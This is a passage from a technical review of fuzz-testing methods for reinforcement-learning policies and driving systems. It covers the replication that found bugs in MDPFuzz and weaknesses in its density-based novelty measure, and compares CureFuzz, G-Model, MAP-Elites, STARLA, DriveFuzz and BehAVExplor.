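Pang and colleagues argued for freshness by comparing MDPFuzz with a coverage-free variant, which keeps a mutant only if it lowers the reward. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the comparison twice, first with the original program after repairing it, and then with a new program they wrote from the published algorithm and tested on more tasks. The coverage-free variant found more faults than MDPFuzz on three of the four tasks with the repaired program, and at least as many on all seven with the new one.

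### Differences between the paper and the code

The code that Pang and colleagues released doesn't compute the density defined in their paper. The published formula multiplies the density of the first state by one ratio for each later step. The code replaces every ratio above 1 with 1:

*p*(*s*₀) × ∏ min( 1, *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / *p*(*s*ₜ) )

Mazouni and Gotlieb think the cap was a deliberate simplification that treats densities as if they were probabilities, which can't exceed 1. But it changes what the score measures. Suppose half the ratios in a 100-step episode are 2 and the other half are 0.5. The published formula multiplies them to 1, while the capped version gives 0.5⁵⁰, which is less than 10⁻¹⁵. Common steps can no longer offset uncommon ones, so a long episode with an ordinary mixture of both looks extremely fresh. If every ratio is above 1, the cap sets them all to 1 and the score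 depends only on the initial state.

The code also updates the two Gaussian mixtures from only part of each episode, whereas DynEM as described in the paper uses every state. It updates the mixture for single states from the first state alone, and the mixture for pairs from 10% of the states. Pang and colleagues told the replicators by email that this was a good compromise between efficiency and accuracy, because the mixtures only have to approximate the correlations between states. They added that the mixtures are not powerful enough to model long sequences.

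The gain in speed is real, but a model trained only on initial states has no information about the rest of the episode. In CARLA, for example, the car under test always starts at rest, so the model would probably give a low density to any state in which the car is moving. Because that density is the denominator of the ratio, the ratio would be large, and the cap would cut it to 1.

Some settings also differed. The public code used five Gaussians per mixture for ACAS Xu and one for Coop Navi, instead of the 10 in the original experiments. Pang and colleagues attributed this to later changes for testing and debugging. The code also sampled a fixed number of initial states instead of sampling for two hours. Pang and colleagues confirmed the two-hour sampling time but did not explain the difference.

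### Bugs in Coop Navi and BipedalWalker

The original program has a separate copy of the fuzzer for each task, so a bug can affect one task and not the others. The worst bugs were in Coop Navi. The program stored a reference to the live state in the corpus instead of a copy of the initial state, so the stored state changed as the episode ran. By the end of the episode, the "initial" state in the corpus was a final state, with the agents already at their landmarks or in a collision. Mutants of such states tend to produce very short episodes, and a crash in one of these episodes is poor evidence of a fault in the policy.

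Another bug affected the energy of the Coop Navi seeds. The program computed a slightly shifted start for each seed but never loaded it into the simulator. It therefore ran the stored start twice, which should have given the same reward both times and a sensitivity of zero. The first bug hid this one by changing the stored state between the two runs. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that repairing only the first bug would make every sensitivity zero and cause the program to fail with a fatal error.

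In BipedalWalker, someone had disabled the lines that ensure a mutant differs from its parent, so about 20% of mutations changed nothing. That rate is expected if a mutation adds one random integer from 0 to 4, since one of the five values is zero. Fixing this made no difference to the results.

The public code also had a coverage-free variant for only one task, BipedalWalker, and that variant still computed the density of every episode without using it. When the replicators asked about the other tasks, Pang and colleagues suggested changing only the condition for keeping a mutant. A variant made this way spends as much time computing density as the full MDPFuzz does, so it loses the main advantage of leaving coverage out.

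### The repaired program

For the rerun, Mazouni and Gotlieb restored the original settings and the two hours of sampling. They also built a coverage-free variant for every task by removing all the density computation. They ran each version three times for 12 hours, but doubled the sampling and fuzzing times for CARLA because it is slow. They also ran the unrepaired versions to see whether the bugs could explain the original results.

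The coverage-free variant found more faults in ACAS Xu, BipedalWalker and the repaired Coop Navi, and led from the start of fuzzing. On these three tasks, it ran as many tests in under six hours as MDPFuzz ran in 12. MDPFuzz found more faults in CARLA, even though the variant ran as many tests in 16 hours as MDPFuzz ran in 24.

Coop Navi gives the clearest evidence that a bug affected the original conclusion. With both bugs present, or with only the stored states partly repaired, MDPFuzz beat the variant, as Pang and colleagues had reported. After the full repair, the variant beat MDPFuzz. Mazouni and Gotlieb conclude that the bugs were already present when Pang and colleagues ran their experiments. The repaired version also ran fewer than half as many tests as the others, so the half-million mutations in the original Coop Navi results probably include many episodes that ended almost immediately.

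The replicators found no comparable bug for ACAS Xu, so the result there needs a different explanation. They suspect that the original variant still computed densities, as the BipedalWalker code did, which would have reduced the number of tests it could run in 12 hours. Their own variant ran many more tests because it computed no densities, but they admit that this doesn't explain why MDPFuzz kept its lead only in CARLA.

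A comparison by time also can't show whether the result occurred because freshness chooses worse tests or because it chooses equally good ones but takes too long to compute.

### Seven tasks with equal numbers of tests

Mazouni and Gotlieb separated the two in their second experiment by giving every method 5,000 tests, however long they took, including the tests the fuzzers ran during sampling. Fixing the number of tests favors MDPFuzz, because its slow density computation no longer reduces the number of tests it can run. Mazouni and Gotlieb wrote the new program from the published pseudocode, without the cap on the ratios or the partial updates. They also added a random tester, which the original evaluation lacked.

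They kept the four original environments, in corrected form, and added three standard ones:

| New task | What the policy does | What a test changes | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | pushes a cart to keep a pole upright | positions and speeds of cart and pole | the pole tilts too far or the cart goes too far |
| Lunar Lander | steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad | the initial push on the spacecraft | it crashes or leaves the screen |
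| Taxi | collects and delivers a passenger on a grid | positions of taxi and passenger, and the destination | a collision or an invalid action |

The replication ran each method five times on each task (three times on CARLA) and compared the medians. MDPFuzz and the coverage-free variant both found more faults than random testing on six of the seven tasks. The coverage-free variant found 175% more faults than MDPFuzz on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. On the other five tasks, the two fuzzers found similar numbers of faults, and MDPFuzz never found more than the variant.

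The paper's conclusion that the variant "systematically outperforms" MDPFuzz is therefore too strong for the fault counts, since most were nearly tied. The large gap on ACAS Xu is also uncertain, because the variant's results there varied widely between runs. It is safer to conclude that freshness didn't help on any task and may have hurt on two. It could hurt, for example, by filling the corpus with unfamiliar but safe starts, which compete for mutations with starts that have already lowered the reward.

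The result for CARLA is harder to interpret, because MDPFuzz won there with the repaired program and lost with the new one. The two experiments differed in the density formula, the updates and the budget. Vehicles in CARLA also choose a direction at random at junctions, which testers can't control, so three runs are few. Nobody ran the capped density in the new program, so the formula in the code may work better in CARLA than the one in the paper.

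The difference in computing time was much clearer. On every task except CARLA, MDPFuzz took more than twice as long as the variant to run the same number of tests, so it spent more time computing coverage than testing the policy. CARLA's simulator is so slow that the extra time hardly matters. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* reports that MDPFuzz's own computation took 0.97 seconds per test on BipedalWalker and 0.23 seconds on ACAS Xu. CureFuzz, the tool introduced in that paper, uses a different novelty measure and took about 0.01 seconds or less on both. The delay therefore comes from MDPFuzz's density model rather than from measuring novelty in general.

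Without coverage guidance, MDPFuzz still chooses seeds by sensitivity and keeps mutants that lower the reward. Together, these two rules usually outperform random testing. Mazouni and Gotlieb did not test them separately, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

### The tie on Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander was the only task where neither fuzzer beat random testing. The space should have been easy to search, because the replicators fixed the landscape and varied only the initial push, which has two components between −1,000 and 1,000. They suspected that the faults were spread evenly over this square, so guidance could not steer the search toward areas with more faults.

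To check, Mazouni and Gotlieb ran the policy from four million evenly spaced starts. About 0.5% of them failed, and the failures were concentrated in certain regions, such as the corner with a strong push to the right and downwards. A good fuzzer should have moved towards these regions, and they take the tie as a sign that small mutations explore the space poorly.

The low failure rate also makes differences harder to detect. At 0.5%, random testing would find about 25 faults in 5,000 tests, give or take about five by chance. A fuzzer that found 20% more would often look no better than random testing, although one that found twice as many would stand out. Another possible cause is that neither MDPFuzz nor the variant mutates a start that has already led to a crash, so they can't work outwards from a fault in a dense region.

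### Why the density threshold separates so little

MDPFuzz's density threshold of 0.01 is useful only if it separates ordinary sequences from unusual ones. But Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most scores were close to either zero or infinity. The arithmetic below, which is in neither paper, shows why we should expect this and what follows from it.

Because densities can be greater than 1, a product of 100 factors can be extremely large or extremely small. The score is about 10³⁰ if every factor is 2 and about 10⁻³⁰ if every factor is 0.5. This fourfold difference between factors is very small for a state of 17 numbers, the size that Pang and colleagues used for driving. For example, widening a bell curve by 8.5% in each of 17 directions cuts the density at its centre to a quarter.

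The threshold of 0.01 therefore tests whether the typical factor is below 0.955, since 0.955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01. Raising the threshold a hundredfold, to 1, moves this limit only to 1. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, found no substantial differences, and concluded that the exact value is not critical as long as it separates high scores from low ones. A less favorable explanation may be that all three thresholds set nearly the same limit on the typical factor, and nothing ensures that this limit separates new behavior from old.

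The effect of the 0.01 threshold also depends on the units. If all 17 numbers were lengths and the tester switched from metres to centimetres, the density of each state would fall by a factor of 100¹⁷, or 10³⁴. Over 100 states, the score would be multiplied by 10⁻³⁴⁰⁰. To get the same decisions, the tester would have to lower the threshold from 0.01 to 10⁻³⁴⁰². Double-precision arithmetic can't store a positive number below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that multiplied the factors directly would record zero.

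Scores this extreme also weaken the rule that a sequence should count as fresh only once. In Pang and colleagues' illustration, a single update took a sequence over the threshold. But if the score is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the update doubles every factor, the new score is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰, and the next identical sequence still counts as fresh. If nearly all scores are that low, MDPFuzz keeps nearly every mutant. If nearly all are enormous, almost no sequences count as fresh, and MDPFuzz behaves like its coverage-free variant with an added delay. This could explain why MDPFuzz and that variant found similar numbers of faults on five tasks, although the replicators don't report how often each case occurred.

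A change of units at least leaves the order of the scores intact when all the sequences have the same length. Other ways of recording the same state can reverse it. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, examine this problem for systems that flag unusual data. If a function *f* re-expresses the data without losing information, the density becomes

*p*(*f*(*x*)) = *p*(*x*) / |∂*f*/∂*x*|

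where the divisor measures how much *f* stretches the space around *x*. Suppose that a car's speed has a density of 0.02 at 1 metre per second and 0.05 at 20, so that the slow speed is the more unusual. If the tester records the square of the speed instead, the divisor is twice the speed. The densities become 0.01 and 0.00125, and now the fast speed is the more unusual. Le Lan and Dinh show that this happens even when the density model is perfect, so a better model than a Gaussian mixture would not remove the problem. They argue that the tester has to state which differences matter. That applies to distances between states too, since they also change with the units.

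### The 20 parameter settings

Freshness might have failed because of poor settings, so Mazouni and Gotlieb also tested 20 combinations of five numbers of Gaussians, from 6 to 14, and four update weights between 0.05 and 0.2. No combination was best across the tasks, and most differences were small. Lower values seemed slightly better in some cases. An update weight of 0.05 did best with eight Gaussians on ACAS Xu, and with six on CARLA and Coop Navi.

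This makes it unlikely that the original settings were an unlucky choice. But the slightly better values were at or near the lower end of the range, so the best values may be outside it. All 20 combinations also use the same product of densities, so the experiment can't show how the model would perform if the tester put the state variables on a common scale and averaged the logarithm of the density over the steps.

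### Longer campaigns and the variety of faults

The replication's test budget is small for the fast simulators. In the original 12-hour runs, MDPFuzz made about 161,500 mutations on ACAS Xu, and its advantage over the coverage-free variant appeared only after four hours, or about 54,000 mutations at a steady rate. The replication stopped at 5,000 tests, so it would have missed a late benefit from freshness. The 12-hour runs with the repaired program were long enough to show one, and the coverage-free variant did better there too, but those runs used the capped formula. The small budget is not a problem in CARLA, where 5,000 tests is more than Pang and colleagues ran in 12 hours.

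The study also counts faults without measuring how different they are. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, the same four researchers (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) argue that a tester should look for varied and informative faults rather than as many as possible, since many inputs may trigger similar car crashes. By that standard, a fault count could understate the value of freshness. A fuzzer that leaves a group of similar crashes to explore elsewhere will find fewer faults per hour, but those faults may be more useful to a developer.

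In the replication's one indirect check on variety, Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the faulty starts from all three methods in two dimensions. On BipedalWalker, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Taxi, the methods' faults were spread in much the same way, so there is no sign that freshness added variety. On CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing found widely scattered faults, while both fuzzers concentrated on groups that random testing covered less. On ACAS Xu, each method found some groups that the others did not. Such plots can mislead, especially for CARLA, where they reduce 406 numbers to two.

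Mazouni and Gotlieb advise testers to use simpler methods, such as the coverage-free variant, instead of MDPFuzz's coverage model. They do not extend this advice to every form of coverage guidance, which they say needs more research. Kang and colleagues later cited the study as their reason for testing an updated version of MDPFuzz. By the time of the replication, two other groups had each built a tool on MDPFuzz's loop without relying on its density model.

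## Other measures of new behaviour, 2022–2025

CureFuzz measures novelty with a pair of small neural networks. SeqDivFuzz measures it while an episode is still running and can stop the episode early. Other researchers generate starting states with a diffusion model, sort episodes into a map of behaviours, or merge similar states before searching. All of these methods require someone to choose which features of an episode count, a choice AFL's users never have to make.

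### Prediction error as novelty

Junda He, Zhou Yang and colleagues describe CureFuzz in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*. They adapted random network distillation, a technique that encourages learning agents to explore. CureFuzz has two networks with the same layout, and both take a state as input. The target network *T* starts with random weights that never change. The predictor network *P* learns to reproduce the target's output. The novelty of a state *s* is the predictor's error:

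*e*(*s*) = ‖*T*(*s*) − *P*(*s*)‖²

The target's output has no meaning, so the predictor can match it only by training on that state or on similar ones. Suppose that the state is a car's speed, and that at 10 metres per second the target outputs 0.7 and the untrained predictor 0.1. The error is 0.36. If each training step closes half the gap, the error falls to 0.09 after one visit to that speed and to about 0.02 after two. At 30 metres per second, a speed the car has never reached, the target might output 0.9 and the predictor 0.2. The error there stays near 0.49, because training at 10 has little effect on the predictor at 30. (The paper's introduction describes the method as predicting the states that come next, but the formula and pseudocode compare the two networks on the same state.)

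An episode's novelty is the average error over its states. Unlike MDPFuzz's density product, the average doesn't grow or shrink with episode length. But averaging hides brief events. If 290 states in a 300-step episode have an error of 0.02 and the ten unusual ones have an error of 0.49, the average is only 0.036.

The average also does not depend on the order of the states. MDPFuzz uses pairs of consecutive states, much as AFL records edges, while CureFuzz uses single states, which is closer to recording blocks. Leaving out the order loses less information here than it would in a program, because a robot's state usually includes its speeds, which partly indicate what comes next.

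CureFuzz uses the same rule as MDPFuzz to decide which mutants to keep, but it replaces low density with prediction error above a preset threshold. The predictor keeps improving, so the threshold probably becomes harder to exceed as the campaign goes on.

Novelty also affects how often CureFuzz chooses a seed. The energy of a seed is

*E* = exp(−α*r*) + exp(β*i*) + γ*d*

where *r* is the total reward, *i* is the novelty, and α, β and γ are scaling factors. To get *d*, CureFuzz runs the policy again from a slightly altered start and measures the distance between the two final states. If α were 0.01, a run with a reward of 300 would get 0.05 from the first term and a run with −100 would get 2.7. Unlike MDPFuzz, CureFuzz never gives a seed zero energy, because the exponential terms are always positive.

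The two networks also add far less delay than MDPFuzz's density models. Even in CARLA, with the driver trained by reinforcement learning, they add 0.008 seconds per test, compared with 0.855 seconds for the density models.

### Early stopping and new final states

CureFuzz runs each episode to the end before scoring it. SeqDivFuzz, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, is designed to save simulator time by stopping episodes that look familiar. As Kang and colleagues explain, it compares the unfinished episode with a sample of "golden" reference sequences, and a voting rule determines whether the episode continues. The comparison uses a Siamese network, two copies of one network with identical weights. Each copy turns a sequence into a short list of numbers, and training brings the lists for similar sequences close together.

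Early stopping suits slow simulators better than fast ones, because the comparisons have to take less time than the shorter episodes save. If episodes last 300 steps and SeqDivFuzz stops 60% of them at step 100, the average length falls by 40%, to 180 steps. The comparisons then have to take less than four seconds per episode if a full episode takes ten seconds, and less than 0.04 seconds if it takes a tenth of a second.

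Stopping early can also miss crashes. In BipedalWalker, two runs may look alike on the flat ground before the first obstacle, so a run that resembles a safe one at step 100 may still end in a fall at step 150.

Li, Wu and colleagues took a different approach in *Generative Model Based Testing on Decision Making Policies*, published in 2023. Their tool, which later papers call G-Model, has no seeds to mutate. It generates starts with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise from examples and can then turn pure noise into new examples. The method works as follows:

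1. Li and colleagues train the diffusion model on ordinary test inputs.
2. The model generates new starts, and the policy runs from each one.
3. The tool compares each episode's final state with earlier final states and gives a higher reward to unfamiliar ones.
4. It fine-tunes the diffusion model on that reward, so that the model generates more starts with unfamiliar endings, and returns to step 2.

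Li and colleagues say that the generator adapts easily to different search spaces and keeps the tests valid. A model trained on valid starts will probably produce mostly valid ones, but this is a weaker safeguard than MDPFuzz's explicit limits on mutations, and the fine-tuning is meant to move the model away from ordinary starts. The method is also slow because it retrains its model in every round.

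A final state is easy to compare because its size doesn't depend on the episode's length, and in a crash it describes the crash itself. But it leaves out how the policy got there. A car that runs a red light and hits a fence may end in nearly the same state as one that skids into the same fence. He et al. object to G-Model for this reason, since an episode usually contains hundreds of earlier states.

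*Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024) uses a language model to generate tests. It counts the distinct initial states, final states and states overall in the failing runs, and reports the three counts separately.

### Crash counts for CureFuzz and G-Model

He and colleagues ran CureFuzz, MDPFuzz and G-Model on the five policies from the original MDPFuzz experiments. Each run lasted 12 hours, and they repeated each one five times. They also tested CureFuzz without its novelty measure. The average numbers of crashes were:

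| Policy | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz | CureFuzz without novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 | 46 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 | 46 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz found more crashes than MDPFuzz on every policy, and more than G-Model on every policy except Coop Navi. On Coop Navi, G-Model found many crashes with the agents near the edge of the permitted area, while CureFuzz's crashes were more spread out.

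The last column seems to contradict the 2024 replication, in which removing MDPFuzz's novelty measure did no harm on most tasks. Removing CureFuzz's novelty measure cut crashes by between 44% and 84%. MDPFuzz's density product may be a poor measure of novelty, and CureFuzz's prediction error a better one. The rest of CureFuzz may also work badly on its own, since without novelty it found fewer crashes than MDPFuzz on four of the five policies. Removing the measure also changes both which mutants CureFuzz keeps and which seeds it chooses, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

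On BipedalWalker, CureFuzz without its novelty measure still found nearly three times as many crashes as MDPFuzz. Part of CureFuzz's advantage there must therefore come from something other than novelty, probably the time it saves by not computing densities.

He and colleagues did not include random testing, so the table doesn't show how many crashes a tester could have found without guidance. They also used the official release of MDPFuzz, which contained the bugs that Mazouni and Gotlieb later found, so MDPFuzz's Coop Navi figure is the least reliable.

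He and colleagues also retrained the ACAS Xu networks on the crashes CureFuzz had found. A new CureFuzz run then found 55 crashes, 73% fewer than before. As in MDPFuzz's repair experiment, the same fuzzer supplied both the training data and the test. *Learning from the Test* (2026), by other researchers, uses CureFuzz for its safety tests and saves every episode, including the safe ones, as data for training an agent offline.

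### A map of behaviours

Mazouni and colleagues borrowed their method from quality-diversity optimisation, a family of search algorithms for finding many good solutions that work in different ways. Robotics researchers usually use these algorithms to find a varied set of good policies, whereas testers keep the policy fixed and search for starting conditions that make it behave in different ways and perform badly.

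The tester first chooses a few behaviour descriptors, which are numbers that summarise what the policy did in an episode. Dividing the range of each descriptor into intervals gives a grid of cells. MAP-Elites, a widely used algorithm of this kind, fills the grid as follows:

1. It runs the policy from random starts and places each run in the cell that matches its descriptors.
2. It picks stored starts, mutates them and runs the policy again.
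3. If a new run falls in an empty cell, the algorithm stores it.
4. If the cell is occupied, the new run replaces the old one only if it has a lower total reward.

For BipedalWalker, one descriptor could be the share of the course that the robot covers, from 0 to 1. The other could be the average angle of its body, from −0.5 to 0.5 radians. Ten intervals for each give a 10-by-10 map. Five made-up runs arrive in order:

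| Run | Distance | Body angle | Total reward | Fall? | Cell (distance; angle) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 240 | no | 0.8–0.9; 0.0–0.1 | store |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 230 | no | 0.8–0.9; 0.0–0.1 | replace run 1 |
| 3 | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0 | yes | 0.3–0.4; −0.3 to −0.2 | store |
| 4 | 0.38 | −0.27 | 10 | yes | 0.3–0.4; −0.3 to −0.2 | discard |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 235 | no | 0.8–0.9; 0.3–0.4 | store |

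Runs 2, 3 and 5 now fill three of the map's 100 cells. Run 5 stays despite its high reward because the robot had not gone so far with its body at that angle in any earlier run. Run 4 drops out even though the robot fell. If run 3 ended in a pit and run 4 at a stump, the map has lost a different kind of failure, because neither descriptor distinguishes pits from stumps.

The map can hold no more starts than it has cells, whereas MDPFuzz's corpus has no such limit. MAP-Elites also compares a run's reward with that of another run that behaved similarly, while MDPFuzz compares it with the parent's. MAP-Elites can mutate run 3, which MDPFuzz cannot do because the run ended in a crash.

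Mazouni and colleagues used 50 intervals per descriptor, or 2,500 cells. They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated every experiment ten times. They also tried Novelty Search, an older algorithm that ignores reward and favours runs whose descriptors are far from those of their three nearest neighbours. The table shows how many faults each method found relative to random testing:

| Task | Descriptors | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
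|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | distance, body angle | +30% | +56% | +17% |
| Lunar Lander | horizontal position and vertical speed at first contact with the ground | up to +206% | up to +152% | about equal |
| Taxi | number of actions before pick-up, and from pick-up to drop-off | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Its large gain on Lunar Lander fits the replication's finding that failures there lie close together. A search that can mutate a starting state that led to a crash can find other failures nearby, which may be why MAP-Elites did so well on that task while MDPFuzz only matched random testing.

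The evidence that the faults were also more varied is weaker. On Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites filled 189% more cells with failing runs than random testing did, but it also found about 206% more faults. The extra variety may come simply from finding more faults. On BipedalWalker, it found 30% more faults but did not fill significantly more cells with them. Counting cells also favours MAP-Elites, since it is designed to fill them.

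For this reason, Mazouni and colleagues also measured how far apart the final states of failing runs were. On Lunar Lander, these states were up to 30% less spread out with the quality-diversity methods than with random testing. Their explanation is that the spacecraft first touched down in many places and at many speeds, but then often hit the same edge of the landscape.

### How quickly a grid grows

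Two descriptors leave out most of what happens in an episode, but adding more soon makes the map too large to fill. A map with *b* intervals in each of *d* dimensions has *bᵈ* cells. *Learning in Sparse Rewards settings through Quality-Diversity algorithms* (2022) points out that 50 intervals in each of three dimensions give 125,000 cells. Ten intervals in each of 15 dimensions give 10¹⁵ cells, which would take about 3,200 years to fill at 10,000 tests a second, even if every test reached a new cell.

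A large map also stops being useful long before it is full. In a grid of 10¹⁵ cells, nearly all of the few thousand tests in one of MDPFuzz's 12-hour BipedalWalker runs could land in different cells. The fuzzer would then keep almost every test, as happens with patterns of active neurons.

The CureFuzz experiments show how much the number of intervals can change the results. He et al. divided each dimension of the state space into 5, 10 or 100 intervals and measured the share of cells each tool reached. On Coop Navi, CureFuzz covered 0.059% of cells with five intervals, 0.00007% with ten and 10⁻¹⁶% with 100. If the grid had 12 dimensions, as Mazouni and Gotlieb count for a Coop Navi starting state, these shares would correspond to about 144,000, 700,000 and one million cells. The percentage falls almost entirely because the grid has more cells.

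He and colleagues also counted a crash as distinct if it fell in a cell of its own. For the CARLA driver trained by reinforcement learning, the average numbers of distinct crashes were:

| Intervals per dimension | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 9.0 | 17.8 | 29.8 |
| CureFuzz | 10.0 | 30.2 | 89.4 |

CureFuzz's advantage is 11% with the coarsest grid and 200% with the finest. On Coop Navi, 100 intervals made nearly every crash distinct, so counting distinct crashes added little to counting all crashes. CureFuzz's novelty measure needs no grid, but He and colleagues still needed one to show that CureFuzz found varied crashes.

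*Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes a variant of MAP-Elites in which the user sets the number of cells the space is divided into. This keeps the map small but makes the cells very coarse. Spreading 1,000 cells evenly over 15 dimensions gives the equivalent of about 1.6 intervals per dimension, fewer than the two needed to separate low from high on each.

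### Merged states and teams of agents

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian and Abdellatif, 2022) presents STARLA, a genetic algorithm that combines and alters whole episodes of states and actions and keeps the best. The first episodes can come from the agent's training records. STARLA reduces the number of states by grouping similar ones into "abstract" states, and it uses these groups to build new episodes out of old ones.

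STARLA combines two episodes by cutting each one at a state and joining the start of one to the end of the other. The two states at the cut must belong to the same abstract state. For example, in one Mountain Car episode the car might pass the bottom of the valley and reach the goal, while in another it might pass the bottom at almost the same speed and then run out of time. Joining the start of the first to the end of the second gives a new candidate failure without running the simulator.

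STARLA favours episodes where the reward is low, the agent is uncertain about its actions, or a learned fault predictor rates failure as likely. The predictor is a random forest trained on the agent's earlier episodes, and it combines the votes of many decision trees. In tests of deep Q-learning agents on two standard problems, STARLA found significantly more faults than random testing.

However, an episode joined without the simulator may be impossible, because the two states at the cut are similar but not identical and the agent might act differently after the join. So the tester has to run the agent at the end to check each candidate. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* adds that a mutated episode can contain states that fit none of the groups from the training data. The fault predictor also depends on old data, so, like Uesato's classifier, it may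 miss new kinds of failure. Coarser groups would allow more joins, but more of the resulting episodes would be impossible, so the tester has to choose how similar two states must be.

The grid problem is worse for teams of agents. If one agent's position can fall in any of 100 cells, the positions of three agents have a million combinations, and those of ten agents have 10²⁰. MASTest, which Ma and colleagues published in 2024, uses a grid to simplify the states and compare how the agents behave. Comparing each agent separately keeps the number of cells small, but it can miss what the agents do together. In Coop Navi, for example, two agents can collide while each is in a familiar cell, because a collision depends on their relative positions. The tester also has to decide whether two agents swapping places counts as a new situation.

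### The choice of features

AFL gets its edges from the program's structure, whatever the program is for. Running a policy in a simulator provides no equivalent set of edges, so the tester has to choose which differences between episodes matter. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) describes this choice in MAP-Elites, where the user selects the dimensions of the behaviour space.

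The choice is less visible in the other methods. G-Model compares only final states, and SeqDivFuzz depends on its reference sequences and on what its network learned to treat as similar. CureFuzz uses the whole state, but its novelty score also depends on the units, because a random network usually responds more strongly to inputs with large values. The tester also decides which variables the state includes.

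Mazouni and colleagues measured the effect of the choice of descriptors by trying four pairs on BipedalWalker. The descriptors included distance, body angle, the force on the joints, the movement of the hips, and how often both feet were off the ground. Depending on the pair, MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more faults than random testing, while Novelty Search found anywhere from 90% more to about 20% fewer. MAP-Elites is probably less sensitive to the choice because it also uses reward, which still guides the search when the descriptors are poor.

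Choosing the features can also be an advantage. A developer who worries about hard landings can make landing speed a descriptor, and the map will show at which speeds the policy fails. AFL has no comparable way to specify which behaviour matters. But choosing features requires knowledge of the task and has to be done again for each new simulator. He and colleagues left DeepHyperion, an earlier tool that also fills a map of test cases, out of their comparison because they had no ready-made features for their environments and lacked the expertise to design them.

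Both Mazouni and colleagues and Kang and colleagues suggest learning the descriptors. *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, a later journal article by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, develops the quality-diversity method further. Kang and colleagues test it under the name QDFuzz and still list its hand-made descriptors as a weakness. Learned descriptors would save the manual work, but the training data and objective would then determine which differences the map preserves. A kind of stumble that rarely appears in the data could still share a cell with an ordinary step.

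## Fuzzing complete driving systems and general-purpose robot models, 2022–2026

In a complete driving system, neural networks usually recognise the objects around the car, while hand-written code plans a path and turns it into steering and braking. Code coverage still seems to be a poor guide for fuzzing these systems, even though the hand-written code has real branches. *DriveFuzz* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) measured coverage while fuzzing Autoware, an open-source driving system, for six hours. Coverage soon levelled off at about 32%, but the car kept behaving in new ways, including colliding and speeding. The code that never ran was mostly irrelevant, such as graphics and unused modules. A driving system runs the same loops on every road, but with different data.

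DriveFuzz therefore scores how the car drives. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, also looked for behaviour unlike that in earlier runs.

| Part of the loop | DriveFuzz | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | a map, a start and a destination | routes, positions and speeds of the other vehicles |
| Mutation | add or change a vehicle, pedestrian or slippery patch, or change the weather | adjust the other vehicles' movements or give them new routes |
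| Feedback | a score for reckless driving | unfamiliar behaviour, or a closer approach to a violation |
| Oracle | a collision, a traffic offence or 60 seconds of standing still | a collision, touching a forbidden line or missing the destination |
| Found | 34 bugs | 16 kinds of violation |

### DriveFuzz and the driving-quality score

Each of DriveFuzz's 40 seeds is a drive in the CARLA simulator on an empty road in sunny weather. Kim and colleagues first checked that the driving system could complete every seed. The fuzzer adds one object or road user per cycle and tries several versions of it. To avoid hopeless situations, it starts road users a few metres apart, limits other cars to 20 mph and pedestrians to 6 mph, and lets nothing appear partway through a run.

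If a run breaks no rule, it gets the score

score = −(*A* + *B* + *T* + *O* + *U* + *c*/*d*)

Here *A*, *B* and *T* are the numbers of frames with hard acceleration, hard braking and hard turning. *O* and *U* count the frames in which the car turns more or less than the steering should make it turn. The smallest distance to another road user is *d*, and *c* is a weight. With *c* = 1, a run with 12 frames of hard braking, three of hard turning and a closest approach of half a metre scores −17. A smooth run with a closest approach of ten metres scores −0.1. DriveFuzz keeps the version with the lowest score and adds the next object to it.

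This loop has no novelty measure or energy. It develops one scenario at a time and moves to another seed if nothing fails within a set number of cycles. In that respect, it resembles the coverage-free variant of MDPFuzz.

In a week of fuzzing, DriveFuzz exposed 18 bugs in Autoware (one already known), 13 in Behavior Agent (a driving program that comes with CARLA), and three in CARLA itself. Kim and colleagues replayed the recordings and traced each failure to a cause, so these totals count distinct faults, unlike the crash counts for MDPFuzz. Most causes were errors in hand-written logic. Behavior Agent's planner, for example, looks for obstacles only in the car's own lane, so the car hits other vehicles when it turns at an intersection. A developer can correct that rule directly, which is rarely possible with a learned policy.

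The evidence that the feedback helps is weaker than the number of bugs suggests. Kim and colleagues fuzzed Autoware from one seed for six hours, three times with the score and three times without it. The score raised the average number of failures from 10 to 19, but those 19 came from only three bugs, one of which the seed had already revealed. In two of the three bugs, the car fails to avoid a vehicle that hits it from the side or from behind, and even a good driver could not always avoid such a collision. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the score helps find more underlying faults.

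### BehAVExplor and the number of different violations

BehAVExplor turns each run into a string of labels. It samples the car's motion every tenth of a second, summarises each one-second window with statistics such as the mean and variance, and sorts the windows into ten clusters, each with its own label. To measure the distance between two runs, it adds the number of positions where their labels differ to the difference in their lengths, then divides the sum by the longer length. AAABB and AABBBCC differ in one of the first five positions and by two in length, so their distance is 3/7, or about 0.43. The fuzzer counts a run as new if its distance from every stored run exceeds 0.4.

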